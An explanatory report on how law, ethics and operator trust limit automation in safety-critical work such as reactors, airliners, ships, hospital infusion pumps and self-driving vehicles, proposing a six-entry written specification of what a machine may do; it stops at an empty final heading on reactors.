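# Legal, ethical and trust limits on automation in safety-critical operations, and how to specify what is automated

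## What it means to automate part of a dangerous job

A safety-critical operation is work in which a failure can kill or seriously injure people, or severely damage property or the environment. Examples include running a nuclear reactor, flying an airliner, operating on a patient and driving a car. Machines already do much of this work, though seldom all of it. How much they do depends on engineering, but also on law, moral judgement and the habits of the people who work beside them, which can prevent a machine from being used for tasks it would perform well. One response is to specify in writing what the machine does, under which conditions, what it may do without human approval, and what happens when those conditions no longer hold.

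### Function, automation, operator, autonomy

A function is something that a person or a machine must do for the operation to succeed, defined without specifying which of them does it. Keeping a safe distance from the car in front is one function of driving. Automation is the use of a machine to carry out a function that a person did or could do. Adaptive cruise control, which measures the gap to the car ahead and brakes when the gap shrinks, automates that one function and leaves most of the driving to the driver.

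The operator is the person who runs, supervises or can intervene in the operation. A driver with cruise control on and both feet off the pedals is still the operator and has work to do. The engineer Thomas Sheridan, on a Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) page, describes supervising automation as planning the automatic operation, programming the computer and monitoring what it does.

"Autonomy" is harder to define, because disciplines use it differently. *Trust & Safety* (Devitt, Horne and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of a robotics roadmap for Australia, reserves the word for systems that work more or less independently under significant uncertainty, and uses "automation" for a pre-defined task in a highly predictable setting. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025) treats the two as ends of a sliding scale. In its example of a robot vacuum cleaner, the autonomy lies in replacing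 the owner's direction about when and where to vacuum, not in the vacuuming itself.

The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), whose standard J3016 defines the levels of driving automation, avoids the word "autonomous". According to Devitt and colleagues, the SAE objected that the word obscures how much a vehicle depends on network connections, outside data and maintenance, and that even a fully automated car follows its user's commands about where to go. The objection is sound for anyone specifying what a machine may do. "Automation" can cover every level, as long as the writer states which decisions the machine takes over.

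### Four reasons why a person still does it

Sometimes the machine cannot do the job. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop of researchers and engineers, describes a vision system that mistakes a person in an advertisement on the side of a moving bus for a pedestrian crossing the road. It also describes a drone that finds a fire on the wall of a building and sprays it. The drone can fly and spray, but it is far from unrestricted use, partly because of uncertainty in what it perceives.

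The law may forbid automating a task, however well the machine performs it. Australian aviation rules, which Devitt and colleagues survey, prohibit a person from releasing an autonomous aircraft without the regulator's approval, even if it has crossed the same empty field a thousand times without a fault. Law can also favour automation. Devitt and colleagues note that Australian safety law requires engineers to reduce risk through engineering before they rely on people behaving correctly.

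People may judge that a machine ought not to do a task, even if it could. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) observes that even in a car at the highest level of driving automation, the passenger still picks the destination. A computer could easily pick one. Farrell and colleagues describe a more serious case, DAISY, a prototype for hospital emergency departments. It applies rules written by clinicians to a patient's vital signs and symptoms, then proposes diagnoses, investigations, treatments and referrals. The clinician makes the final judgement. A designer could connect the rule engine's output directly to the referral system, but DAISY has not yet been used with real patients, so its ability is also unproven.

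Operators may also choose not to use an automated system. Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of automation use defines use as operators voluntarily switching automation on or off. It found that trust, mental workload and risk all influence this choice, but that the choice is hard to predict because these factors interact and individuals differ so much. For example, a ship's officer might silence a collision alarm because it sounds at every passing ferry. The ship then sails without the alarm's help, even though the alarm works, the law permits it and nobody has a moral objection to it.

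These reasons need to be kept distinct because each has a different remedy. Better sensors may remove the first but do nothing in the case of the ship's officer. Written rules often blur the reasons, as does *ARC* (2026), a proposed permit scheme for robots. Where a robot physically assists a person, the scheme allows at most supervised autonomy with live oversight. The limit is lower for clinical actions, which remain those of authorised healthcare staff, with the robot at most their instrument. *ARC* justifies both limits by claiming that physical assistance requires a grasp of the situation that autonomous systems cannot reliably supply without live human oversight. If that is the only reason, a sufficiently good robot would remove the need for either limit. But the clinical limit is worded in terms of whose action it is, and on that reading it would still apply however good robots became,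 so a hospital planning ten years ahead would want to know which reading is intended.

The first two reasons also overlap. Farrell and colleagues report that the nuclear industry makes limited use of AI because developers struggle to show that it is safe for a specific operation. One of their cases is a small wheeled robot that photographs areas containing radioactive material so that people don't have to enter them. Its designers want it to run autonomously, and they propose running an independent safety system alongside it, physically separate from the controls. The robot may well be able to do the inspection, but until someone can show this to the people who must accept it, the job can't be automated, just as if the robot were incapable of it.

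### Ten levels and four stages

Researchers have two classic ways of describing the range between a person doing everything and a machine doing everything. The older comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles, their mechanical arms and their sensors. Deep diving was dangerous and fully autonomous robots did not exist, so the practical course was to have a computer assist the remote operator.

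A system under development in the same laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology illustrates such help. The operator placed a mechanical arm on a nut and pressed a button. The arm gripped the nut, turned it half a revolution and tugged. If it met resistance above a set force, the nut was still on the bolt and the arm turned it again. Otherwise, the arm dropped the nut in a box and returned control to the operator. The operator could take over at any time by pulling the control stick, or stop everything with a stop button.

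Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels for cases between full manual control and full automation. The scale is easiest to follow with a simple example, an imaginary hospital pump that feeds an opioid painkiller into a patient's vein. Too much of the drug slows the patient's breathing and can stop it, so someone or something must pause the pump when breathing becomes too slow.

| Level | What the computer does | The pump |
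|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | A nurse counts breaths and pauses the pump by hand |
| 2 | Offers every option | A screen lists continue, slow down, pause, call a doctor |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists slow down and pause |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends a pause |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The pump pauses once the nurse presses "yes" |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | The pump pauses after 20 seconds unless the nurse cancels |
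| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The pump pauses at once and sounds an alarm |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The pump pauses; the nurse finds out by checking the log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides | The pump pauses and alerts the nurse only to some pauses |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The pump pauses and restarts, and no nurse can overrule it |

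A level 5 pump needs the nurse's approval before it stops delivering a drug, so it keeps delivering if the nurse is out of the room. A level 6 pump stops unless the nurse vetoes it, so it would stop in the same situation. The two designs differ by a few lines of software but would have very different accident records.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for grading the risk of AI agents that companies build for their own use, traces its idea of autonomy levels back to this scale, though it adopts a newer five-level scheme. Sheridan was uneasy about the scale's success, and remarked in 2000 that the level descriptions had been "taken more seriously than were expected". Ben Shneiderman, who quotes the remark in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), objects more fundamentally that a single line from human control to computer control implies that more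 of one means less of the other. Shneiderman thinks designers should aim for high levels of both. For example, the pump at level 7 acts without waiting for anyone, but the nurse gives up very little control if the nurse also sets the breathing rate that triggers a pause and can cancel a pause with one button.

The second description divides the work by kind. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They separated four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. In the pump, a sensor on the patient's chest measures the breathing rate, a computer analyses whether the rate is falling towards danger, a person or a computer decides whether to pause the pump, and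 the motor stops if the decision is to pause. One hospital might automate all four stages, while another might automate everything except the decision, which it leaves to the nurse. A third hospital that distrusts the sensor might have a nurse count breaths and type in the number, then automate the rest.

The first and third pumps could both be at level 7 on the ten-level scale, although one depends on a sensor staying attached and the other on a nurse coming by. The four stages show this difference, but they fit some machines less well than others. For example, once a nurse has set the breathing rate at which the pump must pause, comparing the patient's breathing with that rate is both analysis and decision, and in a sense the nurse made the decision hours earlier.

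Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The psychologist Bainbridge had argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. The approach Bainbridge calls "classic" leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. With the pump automated, the nurse no longer watches the breathing of patients who are doing well and mostly sees those who are not, often when an alarm is already sounding.

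### A form with six entries

A nurse could not learn from either description which patients the pump is suitable for or what it does if the sensor falls off, so a level number cannot serve as a specification. A fuller written statement has to include these details. Different fields have their own names for parts of this statement, but "automation specification" can be used as a general name.

Work on cars and robots suggests what a specification of what is automated should contain. *Defining AI-Native Systems* interprets the SAE driving levels as grading which decisions the machine makes, within what limits, and who is responsible for failures. On that reading, a level 4 car differs from a level 3 car because it must be able to reach a safe state, such as a stop out of traffic, with no human available, rather than because it drives more skilfully. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot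 Teaming* (2026) proposes that a team working with robots should have a written concept of operations. This would set out the people's responsibilities, including moral and legal responsibility for what the robots do, and the conditions under which the robots' autonomy increases or decreases. For example, an unreliable drone near civilians would drop to a lower level of autonomy, while a slow rover mapping an empty building might have full autonomy.

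Put together, and with a place added for proof, these come to six entries.

| Entry | What it states | The pump |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What the machine does | Pauses the painkiller when breathing is too slow |
| Conditions | Where, when and for whom it may do so | Adults on a general ward, with the chest sensor attached and reading |
| Authority | What it may do without consent, and how strongly | May pause the drug; may not restart it or change the dose |
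| The person's role | What the operator does and must be able to do | The nurse sets the trigger rate, answers the alarm, examines the patient and decides on a restart |
| Behaviour at the limit | What happens when the conditions no longer hold | If the sensor signal is lost, the pump stops and calls the nurse |
| Evidence | Why anyone should believe the other five | Tests of the sensor, counts of needless pauses, nurses' response times |

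The entries constrain one another. Suppose the pump stops, as a precaution, whenever the signal drops. If chest sensors come loose several times a night, patients wake in pain, nurses answer false alarms, and before long somebody finds a way to switch the feature off. The choice made in the fifth entry has then created the fourth reason for not automating. A narrow set of conditions, however, is not necessarily a flaw in a design. Farrell and colleagues find that most deployed autonomous systems work only within bounded conditions, and consider many of those bounds deliberate choices that make a system feasible, safe and certifiable.

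Each entry draws on a different piece of work. For the function entry, a search of the law and a moral judgement first remove the decisions that must stay with a person, and one of several existing methods then divides the rest of the task between people and machines. The conditions entry records where and when the automation may act, and some conditions come directly from laws that permit automation only within stated limits. The authority entry comes from settling who is in charge. The person's role comes from working out how control passes between person and machine, and from asking operators what would make them refuse the machine. The fifth entry comes from building the means to keep the machine within its limits.

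Whoever approves the specification needs evidence to support it, and there may not be enough. *ARC* provides no route to approval for its highest level, open autonomy, on the grounds that the available evidence cannot support it. Under the same scheme, if a robot stops meeting the conditions of its permit, the permit is suspended and the robot drops one level without waiting for a human decision.

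## Find the decisions that the law reserves for a person

The law may already reserve part of a task for a person, so before dividing the task between people and machines, the writer of a specification checks the licence conditions, operating rules and liability law that apply to each function. These usually require an operator, a master, a pilot in command or a "natural person" to do something, and rarely prohibit automation explicitly. The terms to search for are therefore those nouns and the verbs that follow them: manipulate, approve, consent, supervise, be present.

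The verb in a rule, more than the noun, determines what a machine may do. If a person must be present, a machine may still do the work while the person watches. If a person must consent, the machine has to wait for approval, which puts it no higher than level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Definitions and exceptions can also change what is allowed, as can the date, since lawmakers and regulators were rewriting several of these rules during 2026.

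### Who may touch a reactor's controls

Section 50.54 of Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations sets conditions on every operating licence for a nuclear power reactor. With a few exceptions, the company that holds the licence may let only licensed operators and senior operators manipulate the controls. "Controls" here means equipment that directly affects the reactor's power or its reactivity, the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or die away. A licensed operator at the controls must know about and consent to any use of other equipment that could affect power.

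A licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running, with a senior operator also in the control room. A table sets the minimum shift on site, such as two senior operators and two operators for one running reactor, or four senior operators and six operators for three reactors running from three control rooms. When staff load or move fuel in the core, a senior operator must supervise directly, and the company may not give that person any other duty at the time, which protects the supervisor's attention.

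Read literally, these rules do not forbid automation outright. The rule on manipulation restricts which people may work the controls, and the eCFR rules on operator licences likewise apply to "any individual" who does so. Software is not an individual, and automatic protection systems have shut reactors down without human approval for decades. The separate rule on presence requires a person to be in the control room. A writer who found only the rule on manipulation could wrongly conclude either that software may never move a control rod or that the control room can be empty.

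A utility may want its reactor's output to rise and fall with demand on the electricity grid, which engineers call load following. Section 50.54 requires the consent of the operator at the controls when a grid controller's signal changes the reactor's power through equipment other than the controls. Part 53 is a newer set of rules that a company can choose instead. Its *Facility licensee requirements*, as they stood in the eCFR in July 2026, allow load following if an automatic protection system with extra-cautious settings, an automated control system, or a licensed person can immediately refuse a demand that would endanger the plant. The writer therefore has to know which set of rules the plant is licensed under before filling in the authority entry.

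Part 53 still reserves the controls for licensed people, but each plant's crew size comes from a staffing plan that the regulator approves. At plants that can limit the effects of an accident without relying on their staff, the eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* extends one general licence to every employee whose job may involve the controls, so nobody there needs an individual licence. Applicants must also meet the section *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, so the person's role, the fourth entry of the specification, is a matter for the regulator as well as the designer.

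Throughout Part 53, the decision to depart from a plant's licence conditions in an emergency stays with a person. This is allowed if the departure is immediately needed to protect the public and no adequate action within those conditions is obvious. A senior operator, or a generally licensed operator where that applies, must approve it first. Designers build automation to keep within stated limits, so giving it the power to set those limits aside is awkward.

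Sometimes the wording is unclear. *Operator requirements*, a rule for sites that store spent nuclear fuel, requires that safety-important equipment be operated by trained and certified personnel or under the "direct visual supervision" of someone certified. A company that wants a robot to move fuel containers can't tell from the rule whether a certified person watching a camera feed would be enough, so the writer should get the regulator's answer in writing before designing around either reading.

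The US rules may soon loosen further. In May 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed new rules, Part 57, for very small reactors (*Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles*, 2026). The commission's summary lists provisions for off-site and autonomous operation and adjusted staffing. In September the commission proposed a broader overhaul that would also cover existing plants. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists more flexibility in licensing control-room staff among the overhaul's ten main changes. Neither proposal changes what a plant must do until the commission issues a final rule.

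### Final authority in the cockpit and on the bridge

Section 91.3 of the US federal aviation regulations makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the "final authority" on its operation. It also lets the pilot break the other flight rules as far as an emergency requires. The section reserves authority over the whole flight rather than the use of particular controls, and it has never prohibited autopilots or the software in many airliners that blocks commands that would stall the aircraft. A specification can automate nearly every movement of the control surfaces and still comply if the pilot decides where the flight goes and how to handle problems. The specification could not let a ground station or a computer take control from a fit pilot who objects.

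US and European rules require two pilots in the cockpit of a large airliner. Manufacturers want one of them to be able to rest during the cruise while the other flies alone, which is called extended minimum-crew operations. Researchers who studied this for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded in 2025 that they could not show it to be as safe as two-pilot flight in present cockpits. A lone pilot may fall ill or asleep unnoticed and has no colleague to catch mistakes, and the resting pilot may be groggy when woken to help. For now, a specification for an airliner has to assume two pilots at work, apart from short breaks, however good its cruise automation is.

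Ships have long had a comparable rule. Under SOLAS, the main international treaty on safety at sea, neither the owner nor anyone else may prevent the master from making a decision the master judges necessary for the safety of life or the protection of the sea. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has been writing a code for ships that sail with few or no people aboard. Its committees agreed that such a ship must have a human master at every level of automation. The master need not be on board but must have the means to intervene when necessary.

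The IMO plans to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026 and bring a mandatory one into force on 1 January 2032. Until then, governments can allow trials under the voluntary code, but SOLAS remains the binding law. The condition that the master be able to intervene will probably be the hardest for designers to meet. A master on land cannot intervene over a broken satellite link, so the specification should state what the ship does while the link is down and set a limit on how long that may last.

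### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

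The list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage and safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft, ships' equipment or cars, which come under their own EU regulations, so a writer working on a cockpit can waste time studying it.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them. Most companies now have until December 2027 (McClune, 2026, *AI's human in the loop means you*), and the deadline for AI built into products that EU law already regulates is August 2028. As of December 2026, Article 14 has been enacted, but nobody has to comply with it yet. Anyone designing a hospital system now should treat it as binding anyway, because the system will still be in service when the duty begins.

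McClune complains that nobody says exactly who the overseer is or how the duty will be enforced. The first complaint is only partly fair, because Article 26 lists the qualities the person must have, though it lets the organisation decide the post, the number of people and their hours. Section 50.54, by contrast, specifies which licence is required, how many people must be present and which room they must be in.

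### Weapons, and a promise without a text

Military rules on human involvement have less legal force than their wording suggests. US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive is department policy, so it binds the department's staff, but the department can amend it without asking Congress. It also does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander who chooses the area, period and type of target, then lets the weapon select among the targets it finds, may well have exercised an "appropriate" level of judgment.

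International law has no clear rule for autonomous weapons. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes the legal framework as contested and incomplete. Whether a machine should ever decide to kill is a separate moral question.

In November 2026 the presidents of the United States and China discussed AI in Shenzhen. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China described the talks more broadly, in terms of keeping AI "always under human control". Without an agreed text, nobody can tell whether "involved" means approving a strike, watching it or being told about it later, and neither government can show that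 the other has broken the agreement.

### From a rule to an entry

A specification should record the legal force of each reserved duty next to the duty, so that whoever later revises the document knows which entries a manager can change and which only a regulator or legislature can change.

| Source of the duty | Force in December 2026 | What the specification records |
|---|---|---|
| Section 50.54, US reactors | Binding; changes proposed in September 2026 | Person's role: a licensed operator at the controls at all times. Authority: no change of power through other equipment without that operator's consent |
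| Part 53, US reactors | Binding on plants licensed under it | Authority: automation may refuse unsafe load demands. Person's role: approves any emergency departure from the licence |
| Pilot in command | Binding | Authority: no function may overrule the pilot's choice of destination or handling of an emergency |
| Ship's master, SOLAS | Binding | Authority: the owner's shore staff and software may advise the master but not block a safety decision |
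| IMO code for autonomous ships | Voluntary, mandatory version planned for 2032 | Behaviour at the limit: what the ship does when the master cannot reach it |
| Article 14, EU AI Act | Enacted; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Person's role: can interpret, disregard, reverse and stop. Evidence: tests with real users that they can |
| Directive 3000.09 | Department policy | Conditions: area, period and target type that a commander sets before release |
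| US–China remarks of November 2026 | Spoken, no published text | No entry; a note to check again if a text appears |

Several duties belong in the authority entry, though the reactor table and Article 14 mostly concern the person's role. None of the duties requires a person to do the whole job.

### When a person counts in law

A company could meet many of these rules on paper just by having a person present. Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, recalls the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an airliner carrying 290 civilians in 1988. In Jones's account, the ship's automated radar system at first identified the aircraft as an enemy, and none of the crew was willing to challenge it. The US Navy's own inquiry put more of the blame on the crew, who had reported that the aircraft was descending when it was climbing. In both accounts, the ship had a trained crew with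 the authority to hold fire.

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights considered automated decisions about people in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026). It found that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement, as quoted in Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026). In the committee's view, a reviewer must be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that the system's output has not already shaped. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

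The committee was concerned with decisions such as profiling prisoners or flagging workers for discipline, and its report is advice to the government. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline for a reply passed without any commitments. The committee's test still applies to dangerous work with little change. A reactor operator who sees only a recommendation before approving it is no better informed than a benefits officer in the same position.

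Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta of the Universidad Central del Este proposes a more detailed test for when someone who signed off an AI-assisted decision should be liable for it under Spanish and French law (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability*, 2026). Under this test, liability depends on whether the person had a real capacity to control the process, and used it. That capacity requires access to the relevant information, a working understanding of the system, a real possibility of contradicting it, and effective power to intervene.

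The level 5 painkiller pump, which pauses only when a nurse presses "yes", illustrates each condition. The nurse needs to see the breathing trace as well as the recommendation, and to know that a loose chest sensor can produce a reading that looks like slow breathing. The nurse must be free to refuse without justifying it to a manager every time. The pause also has to take effect before the patient is harmed, which it won't if the alert goes to a desk at the other end of the ward. A hospital could fail to meet any of these conditions and still have a nurse's approval in the log for every pause.

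Failing them would not decide a lawsuit. Silva Urdaneta holds that a claimant must still show that the poor oversight caused the harm, or at least deprived the patient of a chance to avoid it. A nurse's lack of control also does not automatically make the hospital or the manufacturer liable. A court would have to find out who controlled the conditions that mattered, perhaps the designer who left out the trace or the manager who gave one nurse thirty patients. Logs help to prove all this, but Silva Urdaneta does not count traceability as a form of control. A nurse can have no control even when the logs record every press of "yes". In this account, a breach of Article 14 or 26 of the AI Act may help to show that someone fell below the expected standard of care, but it does not create liability by itself.

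These conditions are one scholar's proposal, and no court has to adopt them. They are still the most useful of these tests for writing the fourth entry, because a designer can check each one before anything goes wrong.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses computability theory, the mathematics of what a computer can work out, to separate arrangements that legal language tends to merge. The person may only monitor the system, or may give a single verdict at the end. In the most demanding arrangement, the system consults the person repeatedly, and each answer changes what it does next. The paper argues that the law should recognise these different degrees of involvement. Any of them would satisfy the presence rule in section 50.54, which covers where the operator is but not what the operator contributes.

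### Do such duties freeze old technology in place?

Critics argue that these duties lock in the technology of their time. The staffing table in section 50.54, which plants had to meet by January 1984, bases staffing on the number of reactors and control rooms because plants then had operators sitting in front of panels. A developer licensed under the same section would need the same four licensed people on every shift as a large plant, even for a small reactor that shuts itself down safely without human help. If their wages make the project uneconomic, the rule will have kept out a reactor that might have been safer.

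Jones supports part of this. In five case studies, including railway safety, traffic enforcement and automated phone calls, lawmakers responded to a problem with automation simply by adding or removing a human. The measures backfired, leaving the value that lawmakers wanted to protect more exposed or their goal further away. Jones blames a focus on what automation can do at the time, and warns that prescriptive rules can be too rigid for systems that combine people and machines.

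But Jones thinks people will always be somewhere in the loop, so the law should address how person and machine work together rather than drop the human. Jones proposes seven principles for this, including detecting and correcting errors and comparing different ways of dividing the work. For the reactor, that would mean finding out what the four people contribute and keeping whatever matters.

Part 53 comes close to doing this. It keeps licensed people in charge of the controls, replaces the fixed headcount with a staffing plan for each plant, and allows automation to block an unsafe load demand. The EASA study also supports the duties, because the two-pilot rule required those who wanted it changed to produce evidence, and the evidence fell short. The rule can still be changed if the evidence becomes strong enough. The critics have a point about speed, however, because US reactor developers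 waited some forty years for an alternative to the 1984 table, and plants licensed under the old rules must still follow that table.

Flexible duties are also harder to enforce. An inspector can count four licensed operators in a control room in a minute, but needs logs, interviews and probably a rehearsed failure to find out whether an overseer could in practice have contradicted the machine. Crick cites Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Green argues that these policies often assume people can do supervisory work that the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably. A regulator that stops requiring a set number of operators therefore needs another way to tell whether the person it relies on can do the job.

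## Find the laws that permit automation only within stated limits

Other laws let a machine act without a person, but only as its approval describes. For example, a regulator might approve a driverless shuttle for one route, in dry weather, below 20 miles an hour. The description has legal force, so a phrase that an engineer wrote to explain the design can determine whether a driver goes to court.

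The terms to search for are "authorised", "intended use", "intended purpose" and "locations and circumstances". They appear in the rules for cars, industrial machines and medical devices, though the consequences of operating outside the described limits differ considerably among the three. Reactor rules contain a similar requirement in different words.

### The self-driving test

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which governs roads in Great Britain, lets the transport secretary authorise a vehicle that passes a "self-driving test". To pass, the vehicle must have a feature intended to let it travel autonomously and be able to do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously if its own equipment controls its motion and no person is monitoring it or its surroundings so that they can intervene immediately. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably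 low risk of a traffic infraction.

The monitoring condition excludes many cars that people call self-driving. If the driver must watch the road, the car does not meet the condition, even if it steers, brakes and changes lanes for hours and the driver rarely has to step in.

The transport secretary judges whether a vehicle is self-driving by reference to the places and circumstances in which its maker intends it to drive itself. The government's explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), give the example of a vehicle that can drive itself only on a motorway during daylight. Its authorisation would not cover driving itself on other roads or after dark.

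A separate statement of principles will set the safety standard. The Act requires the statement to aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, and for better road safety overall. In a June 2026 draft, *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport chose "equivalent" over anything higher. It argues that careful and competent drivers are safer than average, since the average includes people who are distracted or drunk. The department also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, partly because the first fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results.

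### What an authorisation has to name

An authorisation covers named features of a vehicle. For each feature, the transport secretary must specify the locations and circumstances in which it passes the test, how it is switched on and off, and whether it needs a person ready to drive. A car might have one feature for motorways and another for car parks. The authorisation must then make it possible to tell which feature, if any, is engaged at any moment, because the driver's legal position can change when one switches off.

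A "user-in-charge" feature drives for part of a journey, so someone in the vehicle must be able to drive the rest. A "no-user-in-charge" feature drives for the whole journey, as on an airport shuttle bus, and everyone aboard is a passenger.

A user-in-charge feature may have to issue a "transition demand", a timed request for the person to take over. The Act sets aims that the rules for these demands must meet as far as is reasonably practicable. Anyone who could legally be in charge, including people with disabilities, must be able to perceive the demand. The time allowed must be long enough for the person to prepare and take control, and the vehicle must keep driving safely until it ends. The vehicle must then give a second alert, and cope safely if the person still does nothing.

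Every authorised vehicle must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the self-driving test. This will probably be the manufacturer or the software developer. Journeys with no user in charge also need a licensed operator, who must detect and deal with problems along the way.

Much of an automation specification for a car therefore has to follow the authorisation. The authorised feature is the specification's function, the locations and circumstances are its conditions, and the choice between the two modes determines most of the person's role. The list has no separate item for authority, presumably because a feature that passes the test has full control of the vehicle's motion.

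### How liability moves from driver to company

While a user-in-charge feature is engaged, the person in the driving seat commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives. If the vehicle returns control in a situation where careful and competent driving could not prevent an offence, the person is not guilty of that offence either.

The user in charge still counts as the driver for other purposes, and so must hold a licence and stay fit to drive. The immunity ends when the period for a valid transition demand runs out, and it does not cover unpaid tolls or a car that its user leaves parked illegally. Someone who relies on the immunity in court must prove that they were the user in charge and that no transition period had expired, which will be hard without the vehicle's logs.

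If the vehicle commits a traffic infraction, the transport secretary can order the company to change its practices, compensate road users or pay a penalty, and can suspend the authorisation. These regulatory sanctions replace the careless-driving charge a driver could have faced, and the company is not charged with that offence. A bereaved family may reasonably feel that sanctioning a company is not equivalent to charging a person.

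Criminal law still applies if the company misleads the regulator. Giving false safety information, or failing to supply required information, carries up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing facts would have revealed an increased risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone.

Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person, who does not first have to find out which company's software was at fault. The insurer can then claim from anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer. The insurer owes nothing to the person in charge of the vehicle if their negligence in letting it start driving itself at the wrong time was the sole cause of the accident.

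### One van on five journeys

Suppose a self-employed courier owns a van with one authorised feature, which drives on motorways in daylight with a user in charge. The courier does invoices while the van drives. One day the van changes lanes into a motorcyclist and seriously injures the rider. If the whole 2024 Act were in force, the consequences would depend on details the motorcyclist could not have seen.

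| Circumstances | The courier | The company responsible for the van |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight, courier in the driving seat | Immune from charges over how the van drove | Faces sanctions for the infraction, and perhaps suspension |
| Dusk; the van demanded a takeover, and the courier ignored it until time ran out | Liable as the driver, unless the van then broke its rules for handling a missed takeover | Faces sanctions if the van broke those rules |
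| Dark; a faulty light sensor meant the van never asked | Still immune | Faces sanctions, because the van drove outside its description |
| Dark; the courier had installed a software patch to defeat the daylight check | Liable as the driver | May have to explain why a patch could defeat the check |
| Daylight, courier asleep in the back | Guilty of a separate offence: using a vehicle that nobody is in a position to control | May have to explain why the van drove on with an empty seat |

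A driver does not automatically become liable when the vehicle leaves the described limits, as the first and third journeys show. The company is responsible for the faulty sensor, and the courier loses immunity in the dark only by deliberately interfering with the van's equipment or knowing that somebody else has.

In the last case, the van is on a permitted road at a permitted time of day, and the courier's absence may have made no difference to the crash. The new offence still applies because the feature is authorised to drive only with a person in the driving seat. The maximum sentence is five years in prison if the vehicle causes serious injury and life if it causes death.

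The motorcyclist would claim from the van's insurer in all five cases. In the fourth case, if the policy prohibited the patch and the patch directly caused the accident, the insurer could then recover the money from the courier to the extent the policy allowed.

### How much of the Act is in force

Little of this applied by the end of 2026. The official text, up to date to 12 June, listed the authorisation scheme and the driver's immunity as not yet in force. The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves the safety principles. The government announcement *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* said ministers would put them to Parliament in 2027.

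The insurer's duty to pay (*Liability of insurers etc where accident caused by automated vehicle*) has been law since April 2021, but it applies only to vehicles on a government list. Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) reported in June that the list was still empty.

The 2024 Act is coming into force in stages. Sections 55 and 56, which extend older offences of tampering with vehicles and fitting unsafe parts to cover software, are fully in force, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Digital Policy Alert also reports that most of the permit scheme for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026. Restrictions on marketing terms begin on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

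The permits also describe the service, as well as the vehicle. London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) explains that the government grants them but needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority, for any service in London. Transport for London has no say over tests on the same streets. In October 2026 the committee found that fully driverless passenger services were running in several American and Chinese cities, but none had yet launched in Europe.

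A developer preparing for the British market should draft to the Act's requirements now but leave room for change, because the department has yet to consult on the details of authorisation.

### Reactors: assigning each safety function

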